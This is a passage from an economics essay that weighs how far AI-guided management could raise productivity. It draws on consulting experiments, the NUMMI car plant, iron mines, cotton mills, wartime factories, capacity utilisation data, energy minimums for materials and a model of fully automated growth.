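In 2017 the researchers returned to the firms with the same consultancy. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) found that the treatment plants, which had started with 25 percent of the practices and risen to 60 percent, were now using 46 percent. The control plants had fallen from 40 percent to 32 percent. The difference between the two groups persisted, but on these simple averages it narrowed from 20 percentage points to 14. The researchers and consultants had expected a steeper decline.

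Some practices disappeared almost everywhere, and others stayed in every plant that adopted them.

| Practice | Plants that adopted it | Plants that had dropped it by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying written weaving procedures | 7 | 7 |
| Displaying standard procedures for quality staff | 11 | 10 |
| Daily meetings about defects | 13 | 7 |
| Daily monitoring of defects | 16 | 6 |
| Daily meetings about efficiency | 19 | 3 |
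| Recording defects by type | 20 | 0 |
| Monitoring the age of yarn stocks | 11 | 0 |
| Preventive maintenance of machines | 10 | 0 |

The plants mostly kept the practices that had quickly improved quality and stock levels. They tended to drop wall displays and tasks that needed a manager's attention every day. Practices that few plants had used before the experiment were also less likely to last.

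Directors and managers attributed well over half of the practices dropped at the treatment plants to the arrival of a new plant manager. They also said that directors got busy with other parts of the business and that some firms decided a practice wasn't worth the trouble. AI might help with the first two problems, since software could keep checking defects after a manager leaves, but it would help less if the new manager ignored the reports.

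The practices spread inside the treatment firms. By 2017, those firms' plants that had received no consulting used about as many of the practices as the plants that had. But no control firm said it had learned anything from a treatment firm, even though they were in the same industry and area.

The long-run effect on productivity is less certain, because the researchers could not collect output data again and counted looms and workers instead. By 2017 the treatment firms had increased their looms per worker by 51 percent relative to the control firms. The researchers estimated that labour productivity was 35 percent higher, based on how output per worker tends to rise with looms per worker in a separate survey of 94 local textile firms. The effect on TFP may be smaller, since more looms per worker also means more capital per worker.

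### Colombia, Italy and the wartime United States

Two other programmes can be compared with the one in India. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) describes a larger and cheaper experiment with makers of car parts in Colombia. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) studies a programme that brought Italian managers to US firms in the 1950s as part of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe.

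| | India | Colombia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 17 | 159 | 6,065 eligible to apply |
| Basis of comparison | Random assignment | Random assignment | Unexpected budget cut |
| Help | Five months of consulting | 500 hours of individual or 408 hours of group consulting | Study trips to US firms |
| Early productivity gain | TFP up 17% in one year | Labour productivity up 11–14% with group consulting, not statistically significant | TFP up 15% in one year |
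| Later productivity gain | Labour productivity up an estimated 35% by 2017 | No estimate | TFP up 49% after 15 years |

The largest gain in the table, 49 percent, took fifteen years, or about 2.7 percent a year. That is a big effect for a study trip, but far less than tripling productivity within a few years.

The Colombian firms had 59 employees on average. All received a diagnosis and an improvement plan. A third then got individual consulting at about $29,000 per firm, and another third met consultants in small groups at about $10,500 per firm. Both kinds of consulting raised the share of good practices that firms used by 8 to 10 percentage points. Group consulting also raised sales by about 30 percent over the next three to four years. Individual consulting had a smaller effect on sales, which could have been due to chance.

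As in India, the managers had a flattering view of their own firms. In the World Management Survey, Colombian managers rated their firms 3.76 out of 5 on average, while interviewers gave them 2.50. The two ratings were much closer in the United States, at 3.57 and 3.32. Managers who believe their firm is already well run have little reason to ask for advice.

In *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade*, Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney (2026) followed the same firms through official records. By September 2024, 75 percent of the control firms were still in business, and the survival rate was 13 percentage points higher among firms that had received group consulting. The difference was greatest among firms badly managed at the start. Annual sales in the group consulting firms were 55 percent higher than in the control group.

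The 55 percent figure counts closed firms as having no sales, so it combines survival with growth. Among surviving firms the increase was 28 percent, and whether it is statistically significant depends on the method. Sales can also rise without a gain in productivity. For example, a parts maker can increase its sales by winning an order from a competitor, which may not raise the industry's output.

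Individual consulting improved practices as much as group consulting in the first year, but by September 2024 the firms that received it were no more likely to be in business than the control firms, and clearly less likely than the firms in the groups. Its estimated long-run effects on sales and profits were about half those of group consulting and could have been zero, though the sample is too small to show that the two kinds of consulting differed on those measures. The first-year management score therefore seems to leave out something important. Firms in the groups could compare themselves with others, and most of those interviewed later had kept in touch. Four worked together to contest a trade measure affecting one of their raw materials.

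Iacovone and colleagues also mention a different Colombian consulting programme, aimed at exports and productivity, that had zero or negative effects, so good results from one programme do not guarantee that another will work.

In Italy, small and medium-sized manufacturers in five regions could apply to a programme to send managers to the United States, buy advanced American machines with subsidised loans, or do both. After the firms had applied, the US government cut the budget, and only firms in five smaller provinces took part. Giorcelli compared these firms with applicants elsewhere that had wanted the same help. The two groups had been very similar before the cut, so the later differences probably reflect the programme.

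*How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, Giorcelli's article for Microeconomic Insights, reports that 90 percent of the firms that had sent managers were still in business after 15 years, compared with 68 percent of the comparison firms. More than 90 percent of the firms that had sent managers adopted the American practices within three years and were still using them after 15. Managers rarely changed jobs in Italy at the time, and 88 percent of those who made the trip were still at the same firm 15 years later. This low turnover may be why the practices lasted better than in India, where plants often dropped them when a new manager took over.

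New machines alone raised productivity gradually for ten years before the gains levelled off. Firms that received both machines and management training gained more than the two separate effects combined. Good management and better machines therefore seem to increase each other's effect on productivity.

The original lessons account for only part of the 49 percent. In an earlier draft, Giorcelli (2016) found that the trained firms later invested more, hired more graduate managers and spent more on training their workers. The productivity measure also uses revenue, so higher prices could raise it. Adjusting for firms' pricing power made the gains smaller but did not change their pattern over time.

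The Italian training helped weaker firms catch up, with the largest effects in bigger firms that had started with low productivity. In *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (2023), Giorcelli found that participating Italian firms moved closer to American productivity levels over the years. But the firms that never applied were smaller and less productive than the applicants, and they seem to have learned very little from the participants.

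The Italian courses drew on Training Within Industry, a US programme that taught management methods to firms during the Second World War. Bianchi and Giorcelli studied the original programme in 2022 and, according to Iacovone and colleagues, found performance gains that grew over a decade. Because the two programmes taught related methods, their similar results show that those methods worked in two countries, but are weaker evidence about management training in general.

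Results are much more mixed for very small businesses. Bloom and colleagues report that training such firms raised profits in some trials, had no clear effect in others, and had negative effects in a few. One reason may be that a person working alone has little use for formal monitoring or staff appraisals. Local trainers may also be less skilled than those from an international consultancy.

### What the scores leave out

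Management scores may understate what AI could contribute, because they cover only part of what managers do. The World Management Survey leaves out strategy on innovation, marketing and finance, because its designers did not feel able to say which choices are better on average. Yet these choices can determine whether a firm survives. One Colombian maker of rubber parts faced cheap Chinese imports at home. With the consultants' help, it turned to parts for particular car models, where it could compete on quality, and then exported them to countries with similar cars.

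The surveys also don't measure how well a manager solves technical problems. A bakery could score full marks for tracking its batches every hour and still use a poor baking schedule. An AI that found a better schedule would raise output without changing the score. Even the four factors in the Census study leave 56 percent of the labour productivity gap unexplained. Technical skills could account for part of that, but so could newer equipment, loyal customers and data errors, which better advice would not change.

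The scores also reflect things that advice alone can't supply. Eight of the sixteen Census questions concern bonuses, promotion, reassignment and dismissal. An AI could tell an owner that a relative is a poor plant manager, but the owner may already know and prefer to keep him. In the World Management Survey, firms that a family both owns and manages score much lower on average than family-owned firms with an outside manager. Some of those families may never have learned better methods, while others may value control of the firm more than the extra output.

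## How much more can the same plant produce when work is organised differently?

Like some family owners, the people in a workplace can know how to raise output and still not do it. At a California car plant and in North American iron mines, output per worker roughly doubled with much the same equipment. Cotton mills with the same machines differed about sixfold in how many workers they used. Gaps this large make Davidson and Hadshar's figure of 3x for better-run organisations look possible. But a lack of know-how was often not the main cause, so advice alone would have closed only part of these gaps.

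### A car plant under new management

General Motors (GM) closed its plant at Fremont, California, in 1982 and laid off about 5,000 people. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, quotes a 1986 newspaper report describing the plant before it closed. Workers had 800 formal grievances pending, more than 20 percent of the workforce was regularly absent, and the union had to negotiate to get a fan in a telephone booth.

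In 1983 GM and Toyota formed a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI), to build small cars at Fremont. GM supplied the plant, and Toyota supplied $100 million, the car's design and the day-to-day management. Most of the workers NUMMI hired had worked there under GM, and the same union represented them.

According to *Faster Better Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*, NUMMI built almost twice as many vehicles as before with the same labour force. Absenteeism fell below 3 percent, and quality came close to that of Toyota's plants in Japan.

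On the shop floor, Toyota replaced dozens of narrow job categories with small teams whose members could do each other's jobs. The teams timed their own tasks, wrote down the best sequence of movements and revised it when someone found a better one. A worker who saw a defect could pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line.

An outside adviser could describe all of this, but NUMMI also had a new agreement with its workers. AME, a manufacturers' association, reports that the union agreed to treat NUMMI as distinct from GM. In return, the company promised not to lay anyone off unless its long-term survival was at stake. Workers therefore had less reason to fear losing their jobs to a faster method. They also had few alternatives, because three other California car plants had closed at about the same time.

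Since the managers, the methods, the car and the agreement all changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. New equipment may have helped too. *Manufacturing Innovation*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives one reason to think Toyota's methods matter even without new equipment. When Toyota and Nissan first overtook American productivity in the 1960s, they had about as much plant and equipment per worker as the big American carmakers, though in 1983 they had at least twice as much.

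Fremont was also unusually bad, and many considered it GM's worst plant. In a 1993 sample collected by the researchers MacDuffie and Pil, Japanese-run plants in the United States averaged 18.2 hours of assembly work per car, compared with 20 at GM, Ford and Chrysler. A typical American plant that matched the Japanese-run average would have raised output per hour by about 10 percent rather than doubling it.

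### Iron mines that changed their work rules

The iron mines near the Great Lakes provide better evidence, because the economist James Schmitz could check most of the other explanations. His paper *What Determines Productivity?* (2005) describes how high transport costs had protected these mines from foreign competition for almost a century. In the late 1970s, Brazilian ore delivered to Chicago would have cost over 20 percent more than local ore. Then steel production collapsed in Europe and the United States, ore prices fell, and by the early 1980s Brazilian ore was over 20 percent cheaper. Minnesota's output of iron ore pellets halved between 1980 and 1982, and every mine there closed for a time.

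Output per hour in the US industry had barely changed during the 1970s. Between 1980 and 1987 it doubled.

Before the crisis, the operator of a mining machine was not allowed to change a fuse, replace a wiper blade or tighten a bolt. Repair staff had to do it, and they were divided into almost 30 job categories. If a welder found a job that belonged to a pipefitter, the machine stood idle until a pipefitter came, while furnaces and trucks elsewhere in the mine kept burning fuel. At the change of shift, a van drove each truck's driver back to a fixed meeting point and returned with the next driver, which could waste 15 to 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

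During the crisis, operators began doing simple repairs, and some mines cut the number of repair categories to a handful. Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, estimated that it would need two fewer repair workers for every five operators who looked after their own machines. The repair staff's share of hours there fell from 50–55 percent to about 28 percent. Total employment halved, yet output returned to its pre-crisis level.

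Schmitz found that other causes contributed little. Closing weak mines never accounted for more than 7 percent of the gain in Minnesota. The mines adopted no major new technology, and investment relative to output was at a record low. The US steel industry got much better technology, but its output per hour rose by only 63 percent from 1980 to 1988, compared with 103 percent in iron ore. Steel firms were also in trouble, but nobody doubted that their industry would survive.

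Canadian data make it possible to separate TFP from the effect of using more materials and machinery per hour. By 1989, output per hour in Canada's iron mines had risen to 1.79 times its 1981 level:

1.79 = 1.48 (TFP) × 1.08 (materials per hour) × 1.12 (capital per hour)

Measured in logarithms, TFP therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Capital per hour rose because the mines used far fewer hours of labour, not because they bought many machines.

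The mines had not kept the old rules out of ignorance, since any manager could see a machine standing idle. One theory is that workers took part of the mines' profits as easier work. Schmitz considers this incomplete at best, because it doesn't explain why the rules also left expensive machines idle. He suggests that workers and managers could not agree on how to divide the gains from changing the rules, or did not trust each other to keep an agreement. The local towns might also have taken some of the gains by raising their tax on ore.

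The threat of closure made agreement easier, but many workers lost their jobs, and those who stayed took large wage cuts. In an earlier draft, *What Determines Labor Productivity?*, Schmitz (2001) attributed the gains partly to workers putting more effort into each hour.

A mine can change its rules without a crisis if its owners are willing to fight. Robe River in Australia was not in danger when new owners abruptly introduced new work practices in July 1986. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut down for periods, but within a few months the owners had won on most points. Over the next five years output rose by about 75 percent and output per hour tripled, which implies about 40 percent fewer hours worked. The new managers said they could delay opening a new site because the existing equipment could now produce enough ore.

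### Cotton mills with the same machines

Cotton mills with the same machines can staff them very differently. *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987) compares mills around the world in about 1910. Most mills outside North America used British machinery, and many had British managers. The table shows how much machinery each worker tended.

| | Weekly wage | Spindles per spinner | Plain looms per weaver | All machinery per worker (Britain = 100) |
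|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 902 | 8.0 | 146 |
| Britain | $5.00 | 625 | 3.8 | 100 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 327 | 2.9 | 63 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 190 | 1.6 | 26 |
| India | $0.78 | 214 | 1.9 | 25 |
| China | $0.54 | 168 | 1.5 | 24 |

The New England figure for all machinery is somewhat too high for a fair comparison, because North American mills had many automatic looms, which needed less attention. But the pattern also appears among spinners and on individual machines throughout the mill.

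Low wages would explain why a mill used more workers only if the extra workers saved something else, for example by getting more yarn from each machine. Clark found no evidence that low-wage mills got more output per machine-hour than British mills in 1910. Even if Chinese mills had got 15 percent more, that would have justified only about a seventh of their extra workers.

Inexperience doesn't explain much either. Mills in the southern United States were growing almost as fast as China's and hired farming families who had never worked in a factory, yet Chinese mills used more than five times as many workers per machine. The workers' own abilities also don't seem to have been the limit. More than a quarter of the workers in northern US cotton mills were Polish, Portuguese, Greek or Italian, and mills in those countries used three to six times as many workers per machine as New England mills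 did.

In India, visitors in the 1920s thought workers could handle more machines but refused to. One of them, Arno Pearse, watched two spinning frames in a Bombay mill for three minutes and saw no broken threads. The workers told him they were satisfied with their pay, and that taking on more machines would be unfair when so many men were looking for work. In 1928, managers' attempts to raise the number of machines per worker led to a large strike in Bombay.

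Clark doubts that strong unions explain the differences, because the number of looms that weavers resisted was higher in countries with higher wages. Indian weavers resisted running a second loom, French weavers a fourth and British weavers a sixth. Clark attributes the differences to the local environment or culture, but can't say which features of those places mattered.

"Culture" here means whatever remains after Clark has ruled out other causes, and Clark may have ruled out management too quickly. A mill with a British manager wasn't necessarily well run. Much of the testimony about lazy or stubborn workers comes from British and American visitors, who may have been too ready to blame the workforce. Low wages could also have weakened the incentive to change, since a Chinese mill saved 54 cents a week by removing a worker and a British mill saved $5. Even so, Clark's figures suggest that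 Chinese mills competing with British cloth could have earned about 22 percent a year on their capital, instead of 15.5 percent, if their workers had looked after as many machines as British workers did.

Staffing customs changed slowly in Britain. The average English weaver looked after 2.2 power looms in 1850 and 3.4 in 1906, although the later looms ran about 50 percent faster.

### Wartime factories with urgent orders

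American aircraft factories became much more productive during the Second World War. Ilzetzki (2023) measured this in *Learning by Necessity*, using monthly reports that factories had to send to the air force. From the start of 1942 to the wartime peak, hours worked and factory floor space each rose by a factor of about 2.5, while the number of aircraft produced rose by a factor of 3.5. Factories therefore produced about 40 percent more aircraft per hour worked and per unit of floor space. Measured by weight, the gain was far larger, because aircraft were getting heavier.

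Before the war, factories built most aircraft almost by hand to each buyer's specifications. During the war, they moved to production lines with standard, interchangeable parts. No factory could have arranged this alone, because the military had to agree to buy standard models and modify them later in its own centres. Factories also passed more work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism.

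The factories that built the most aircraft during the war were also the most productive. Economists have often treated this as a classic case of learning by doing, in which workers and managers get better with practice. But Ilzetzki found that these factories had already been more productive, which may be why they got the orders. To isolate the effect of demand, Ilzetzki used changes in orders that came from military strategy rather than from a factory's own efficiency. The invasion of Italy, for instance, increased the need for transport aircraft, so factories making them got more orders. On average, 1 percent more demand raised a factory's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year.

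The effect was 60 to 100 percent larger in factories whose capacity utilisation was already high. A factory with few idle machines can't meet new orders just by running them longer, so it has to find a better method. Most contracts reimbursed a factory's costs and added a fixed fee per aircraft, so the pressure to improve came much more from the need to deliver more aircraft than from the chance to profit by cutting costs.

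In 1937, Germany switched from contracts that reimbursed costs to fixed-price contracts, which let aircraft makers keep what they saved. The economic historians Scherner and Streb studied audits of six producers and found steady improvement afterwards, rather than the sudden "armament miracle" often credited to the minister Albert Speer.

New equipment may explain some of the American gain. Ilzetzki measures capital mainly by floor space, which doesn't show whether a factory had installed better machine tools. Overlooked capital seems to have mattered a great deal in building Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the war. Thompson (1997) studied Calship, one of the largest yards, in the draft paper *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* He found that output per worker rose as the yard added equipment and as quality fell, with more ships developing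 fractures serious enough to endanger their crews. Added equipment and lower quality, together with changes in technology and capacity utilisation, accounted for almost all of the gain in output per worker. Evidence from one yard doesn't settle the question for the whole programme, but it casts doubt on any account of a productivity miracle that omits equipment and quality.

The wartime gains also depended on long runs of a few products. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that mass production of ships and aircraft had little relevance after the war, and finds that TFP in US manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1948. Without wartime demand, improvement on unchanged equipment can be much slower. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, output per hour rose by about 2 percent a year, or roughly 35 percent in total, over 15 years with no new investment.

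### When people know how but don't do it

People at the iron mines had the necessary machines and knew about the waste. Incentives and institutions kept output down, because the people who had to change their work couldn't be sure they would share in the benefit.

The same problem could arise in Bakery A, where the staff bake 400 loaves in 40 hours of work a day. Suppose they know a way to do it in 30 hours, which would save $200 a day at $20 an hour. If the owner gave the bakers half of that, everyone could be better off. But once they reveal the method, the owner can cut ten hours of work and keep the full $200. If the bakers expect this, they will keep working the old way. They would learn nothing new from an AI adviser that recommended the faster method.

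AI could still help with parts of this problem. It could measure how long each machine stands idle and estimate what a work rule costs, as Minntac's managers did for their repair staff. It could also guide a machine operator through a repair that once needed a specialist, which would weaken the practical case for narrow job categories. A reliable record of the savings might make them easier to share, if workers could check the figures themselves.

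But AI can't make an owner's promise believable. NUMMI's workers had a commitment on layoffs in their contract. An AI system could draft such a clause but couldn't force a company to offer it. An AI adviser also can't decide who should lose out when a change eliminates some people's jobs. If AI makes some firms much more productive, it may put pressure on their rivals, as Brazilian ore did on Minnesota's mines. The rivals would then have a stronger reason to change, though some might close first.

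Close monitoring could make workers less willing to cooperate. In Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, workers wear cameras and microphones, so the AI could record every pause and every quicker way of doing a task. Workers who expect their fastest pace to become the required minimum have a reason to slow down, which economists call the ratchet effect. They may also hide shortcuts from the AI, which would then base its advice on misleading data. Workers can also fight new demands openly, as they did in the Bombay strike and at Robe River.

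Workers don't always resist tightly specified work. NUMMI timed tasks closely and still had very low absenteeism. But its workers did much of the timing themselves and had some protection if they found a way to do a job with fewer people. Workers have neither advantage when a camera monitors them and only their boss sees the results.

Mass unemployment among office workers would also affect these negotiations, because those who lost their jobs would compete for manual work. Davidson and Hadshar count on them to double the manual workforce. Existing workers might accept new rules out of fear, as many miners did in Minnesota. Or they might refuse to take on more work each, as the Bombay spinners did because so many others needed jobs.

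## Where do equipment, energy and materials set the limit?

Even when workers and managers agree on a better method, their equipment limits how much they can produce. On a badly run production line, better methods can raise output by about 40 percent before the line approaches its machines' capacity. A smelter that already runs day and night has much less to gain. Once existing equipment reaches capacity, more output requires new factories, mines and power stations. Electricity generation would probably take years to double even if AI could do all human work.

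### How a production line loses output

Suppose a bread factory has a mixer that can make dough for 1,500 loaves an hour, an oven that can bake 1,000 and a packing machine that can wrap 1,200. The factory can't make more than 1,000 loaves an hour, because every loaf has to go through the oven. A faster mixer would only make dough pile up. A second oven would raise output by only 20 percent, because packing would then be the slowest stage.

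Daily output also depends on how long the line runs and how much of its bread is fit to sell:

good loaves = rate of the slowest stage × hours running × share fit to sell

The supply of inputs sets a separate limit on output. If the mill delivers flour for 4,000 loaves, the factory can make at most 4,000, however well it runs the oven.

Engineers often score a production line by multiplying three percentages: the share of scheduled time it runs, its speed as a share of its rated speed, and the share of its products that are good. They call the result overall equipment effectiveness, and many manufacturers treat 85 percent as a very good score. The table follows the bread line through one eight-hour shift, when it is rated to produce 8,000 loaves.

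| | Badly run | Well run |
|---|---|---|
| Hours running | 6.4 (80%) | 7.2 (90%) |
| Loaves baked per hour | 800 (80%) | 950 (95%) |
| Share fit to sell | 94% | 99.5% |
| Good loaves per shift | 4,813 | 6,806 |
| Share of rated output | 60% | 85% |

The well-run line makes 40 percent more bread with the same oven but uses only 34 percent more dough, because it throws less bread away. AI could help reduce all three losses, for example by predicting breakdowns or finding the oven settings that burn the fewest loaves.

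A line that never stopped, slowed down or spoiled a loaf would make 8,000 loaves, only 18 percent more than the well-run line. Engineers can sometimes run a machine faster than its rating, but to make more than that, the factory needs a bigger oven or longer hours. Running three shifts a day instead of one would triple output without a new oven, as long as the factory could find the workers and flour and sell the bread. A plant that runs one shift therefore has much more room to grow than one that never closes.

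### Idle capacity in American industry

Blast furnaces, aluminium smelters, large chemical plants and many mines already run close to round the clock, because their equipment is expensive to leave idle and often slow to restart. Light manufacturing, construction, repair and services have more idle time. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 series of technical posts on the model behind his estimates, assumes that construction operates for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and electricity and other utilities for the equivalent of 140.

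An industry that never stops can still raise its output per worker, as the Minnesota iron mines did by employing fewer people.

The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) gives these figures for the United States, in percent:

| | Capacity utilisation, September 2026 | Average, 1972–2025 | Highest in the booms of 1988–89 and 1994–95 | Growth of capacity over the past year |
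|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 75.9 | 78.2 | 85.5 | 1.0 |
| Mining | 87.5 | 85.2 | 88.6 | −0.1 |
| Electricity and gas utilities | 73.8 | 84.0 | 93.2 | 3.1 |
| All industry | 76.9 | 79.4 | 85.2 | 1.2 |

If every plant ran at 100 percent of capacity, industrial output would rise by 30 percent. Returning to the utilization rate of the late 1980s would add 11 percent. Some of the slack is hard to use. For example, a power station that meets the evening peak may stand idle at night, when nobody needs its electricity.

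Materials would probably run short before factory capacity did. Makers of finished goods were using 73.7 percent of their capacity in September, so they could in principle produce 36 percent more. Producers of crude materials, such as ore and fuel, were at 84.0 percent and could produce only 19 percent more. Imports and less waste could make up part of the difference.

The Census Bureau asks factories how much they could make under normal conditions without adding hours (full production) and how much they could make by running day and night, as in a war (emergency production). Binder's model suggests that if robots did all the work and cost nothing, the economy could grow at a sustained rate of at most 0.61 a year with plants running as they do now and 0.85 a year at emergency levels.

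The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* also asks plants why they produce less than they could. The reasons include too few orders, too few workers, missing materials and equipment that can't produce more. AI could help a plant train workers faster or find another supplier, but it can't create orders by improving the production line. Demand clearly matters a great deal. In 2009 utilisation in manufacturing fell to 63.4 percent, even though factories knew how to run their machines as well as before.

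If there is a rush to build robots, Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. This would raise the prices of physical goods in the short run and make it worthwhile to restart idle factories. The slack due to weak demand could then disappear quickly, but using it would contribute a small part of a tenfold rise in output.

### How much energy and raw material a ton requires

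The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for making some materials. Turning iron ore into a ton of pig iron, the crude metal from which most steel is made, takes at least 6.6 gigajoules, according to Worrell and Carreon (2017), in *Energy demand for materials in an international context*. A modern blast furnace uses 12.5 to 15 gigajoules. Making a ton of aluminium from alumina, a refined white powder, takes at least 6 megawatt-hours. The best smelters use just under 13, and the world average in 2015 was 14.3.

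Producers thus use roughly twice the minimum energy, but existing plants cannot close most of that gap. Worrell and Carreon estimated how much energy each industry would save if all its plants matched the best practice already in commercial use. The last column below converts those savings into the extra output that the same energy would allow.

| Material | Energy saved at best practice | Extra output from the same energy |
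|---|---|---|
| Steel | 20% | 25% |
| Cement | 20–25% | 25–33% |
| Ammonia, used mainly for fertiliser | 11–25% | 12–33% |
| Aluminium | 4–7% | 4–8% |

These estimates use data from around 2005 to 2007, and China has since closed many inefficient steel and cement plants, so part of the saving has probably happened already. But the 20 percent estimate for steel may be too low. The paper's regional estimates range from 15 percent in Japan and South Korea to 55 percent in Russia and some of its neighbours.

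Better management could achieve only some of these savings. In petrochemicals, process optimisation, the task closest to what an AI adviser would do, accounts for about 15 percent of the potential savings. Much of the rest involves heaters, motors, heat exchangers and the supply of steam and power. Some of those changes are cheap, but the largest savings in steel require new furnaces or equipment to capture waste gas. Cement makers could also save energy by replacing some of their clinker, the material the kiln produces, with ash or slag, but in some places building standards create an institutional barrier by limiting how much they can replace.

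*The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues, 2013) considers doubling the world's production of steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium by 2050 while halving the energy used to make them. Energy per ton would have to fall by 75 percent. Producing ten times as much with today's energy would require a 90 percent cut. For aluminium made from ore, that means using 1.4 megawatt-hours a ton, less than a quarter of the theoretical minimum. A tenfold rise in the output of such materials therefore requires much more energy, however well firms are managed.

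Recycling avoids part of this limit. Melting scrap steel in a modern electric furnace takes only 3 to 6 gigajoules a ton, because the iron has already been separated from oxygen. But the supply of scrap depends on how much metal people throw away, and that can't rise tenfold in a few years.

Chemistry also limits yield, the amount of product from each ton of raw material. Alumina is about 53 percent aluminium by weight, so a smelter needs at least 1.9 tons of it to make a ton of metal. Iron ore pellets that are 65 percent iron can't yield more than 650 kilograms of iron per ton. A good adviser can still reduce spills, rejects and offcuts, which matters more to a furniture maker than to a smelter.

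### When the equipment is out of date

Sometimes a plant lags because its whole process is obsolete. American steel is the best-documented case. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, used Census records of individual steel mills from 1963 to 2002. In 1963, most steel came from integrated mills, which smelt iron ore in a blast furnace and then turn the iron into steel. Minimills, which are far smaller, melt scrap in an electric furnace.

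Between the early 1960s and the early 2000s, the steel industry's output per worker grew fivefold and its TFP rose by 38 percent. About a third of the TFP gain came from minimills displacing integrated mills. When the minimills' own improvement over time is included, the new technology directly accounts for almost half of the gain.

By 2002 the surviving integrated mills were on average as productive as minimills. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that the gap closed because the least productive integrated mills shut down and production moved to the better ones, not because of improvements inside the mills. Closures were concentrated in the products where minimills competed directly with integrated mills.

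The old mills came to run only a little better in those forty years. This doesn't prove that an AI adviser couldn't have improved on that, since the mills' owners and unions may have missed changes that a better adviser would have found. But even a perfectly run blast furnace has to separate iron from ore.

The replacement was slow. Minimills made 24 percent of hot-rolled bar, a basic steel product, in 1977, 40 percent in 1982 and 81 percent in 2002. They took longer to enter the market for sheet steel, which has to be of higher quality, and made only about 15 percent of it in 1997.

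In the steel industry of the 1970s, part of the productivity gap between mills came from the difference between two kinds of furnace. This is a reason to be careful with Davidson and Hadshar's factor of 3x for better-run organisations, although steel is an extreme case, because few industries get such a different way of making almost the same product.

### How long new capacity takes

A large factory takes about six months to build at best; Tesla's plant in Shanghai took 168 days. Most factories take one to two years, and some specialised machines take more than a year to arrive, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

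Power stations vary more in how long they take to build. A solar farm can go up in about a year once it has permits and a grid connection, while a nuclear reactor usually takes more than five years. New mines often take more than a decade from the discovery of the ore to first production, with much of that time spent on exploration, permits and finance. AI might shorten exploration, but governments would have to speed up the permits.

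Construction delays reduce output more in an economy that grows fast. While a factory is under construction, the steel and concrete in it produce nothing. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about 10 months if new capital came into use immediately, and in about 17 months if buildings came into use two years after builders committed the materials. The average delay for materials is shorter than the construction time, since builders use the last of them just before the factory opens.

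Declining ore quality adds to the problem. Copper ore averaged about 2 percent copper in 1900 and averages around 0.5 percent today. When the grade halves, a mine must process twice as much rock for the same metal. The world mines about 23 million tons of copper a year and has reserves of 980 million tons, enough for 43 years at that rate. At ten times the rate, they would last about four years. Reserves include only the ore that miners can profitably extract today, and estimates of all the copper in the ground are five to six times larger. But the new mines would need more trucks, crushers and power for each ton of metal.

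Metals probably wouldn't stop growth altogether. Binder finds that mining is only about 1 percent of output in an economy growing at full speed, so even a large rise in its costs has little effect. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring if the cables are thicker. Oil is scarcer, and an economy that grew fourfold with today's methods would use up most of the remaining reserves while building the new equipment.

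### Electricity after full automation

In Binder's model, AI and robots can do all human work, which removes the limits on skill and labour that AI-directed workers would still face. Electricity growth in the model therefore reflects only the physical limits.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* divides the US economy into 71 industries and starts from what each produces today. Two rules apply to each good:

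output ≤ what the installed equipment can make

investment ≤ output − inputs to other industries − replacement of worn-out equipment − consumption

A computer then searches for the plan that makes the economy grow fastest. The plan can't let living standards fall, and each industry keeps its present methods, except that machines replace the workers. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each multiple of their present output if new equipment comes into use immediately.

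| Output of utilities | Plants run their present hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Realistic construction delays lengthen the first doubling in the day-and-night case from 2.4 years to about 4. If people also consumed half of what the economy produced, the first doubling would take 4.3 years with a half-year delay. Binder's August 2026 article similarly gives about four years for the first doubling of electricity generation and two more for the second.

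In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes little of them compared with what a fast-growing economy needs, and other industries can divert resources to them. Electricity takes longer to expand. It is already a large industry, so there is less to divert, and each extra unit of power requires so much equipment that the economy first has to build up the industries that make it.

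Four years is very fast by present standards. US utilities expanded their capacity by 3.1 percent in the year to September 2026, and at that pace capacity would double in about 23 years. Even so, the model is hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise in all physical output "within a few years". Without construction delays, electricity output would reach ten times its present level in about eight years at present running hours, or in a little over five if plants ran day and night.

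Real progress could be slower than in the model, which leaves out permit delays and treats each industry as if it made a single product. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that advanced computer chips might be the main bottleneck, but doubts that this would prevent fast growth. A table with 71 industries can't test this well because it groups advanced chips with much simpler electronics.

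It could also be faster, since the model assumes no new technology. AI might design factories that use less power, or find ways to get more power from the existing grid. Some output needs little electricity, so an economy could produce much more repair work or light goods before power ran short.

### Moving materials into more valuable products

If steel is scarce, an economy can shift it into products that sell for more per ton. A humanoid robot weighs less than a tenth as much as a car, and Binder expects mass-produced robots to cost tens of thousands of dollars, about as much as many cars. A ton of metal made into robots could therefore sell for more than ten times as much as a ton made into cars. To free up steel, mechanics could keep old cars running longer, and builders could use wood where it is strong enough. On this view, the value of output could rise tenfold even if the steel supply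 hardly grew.

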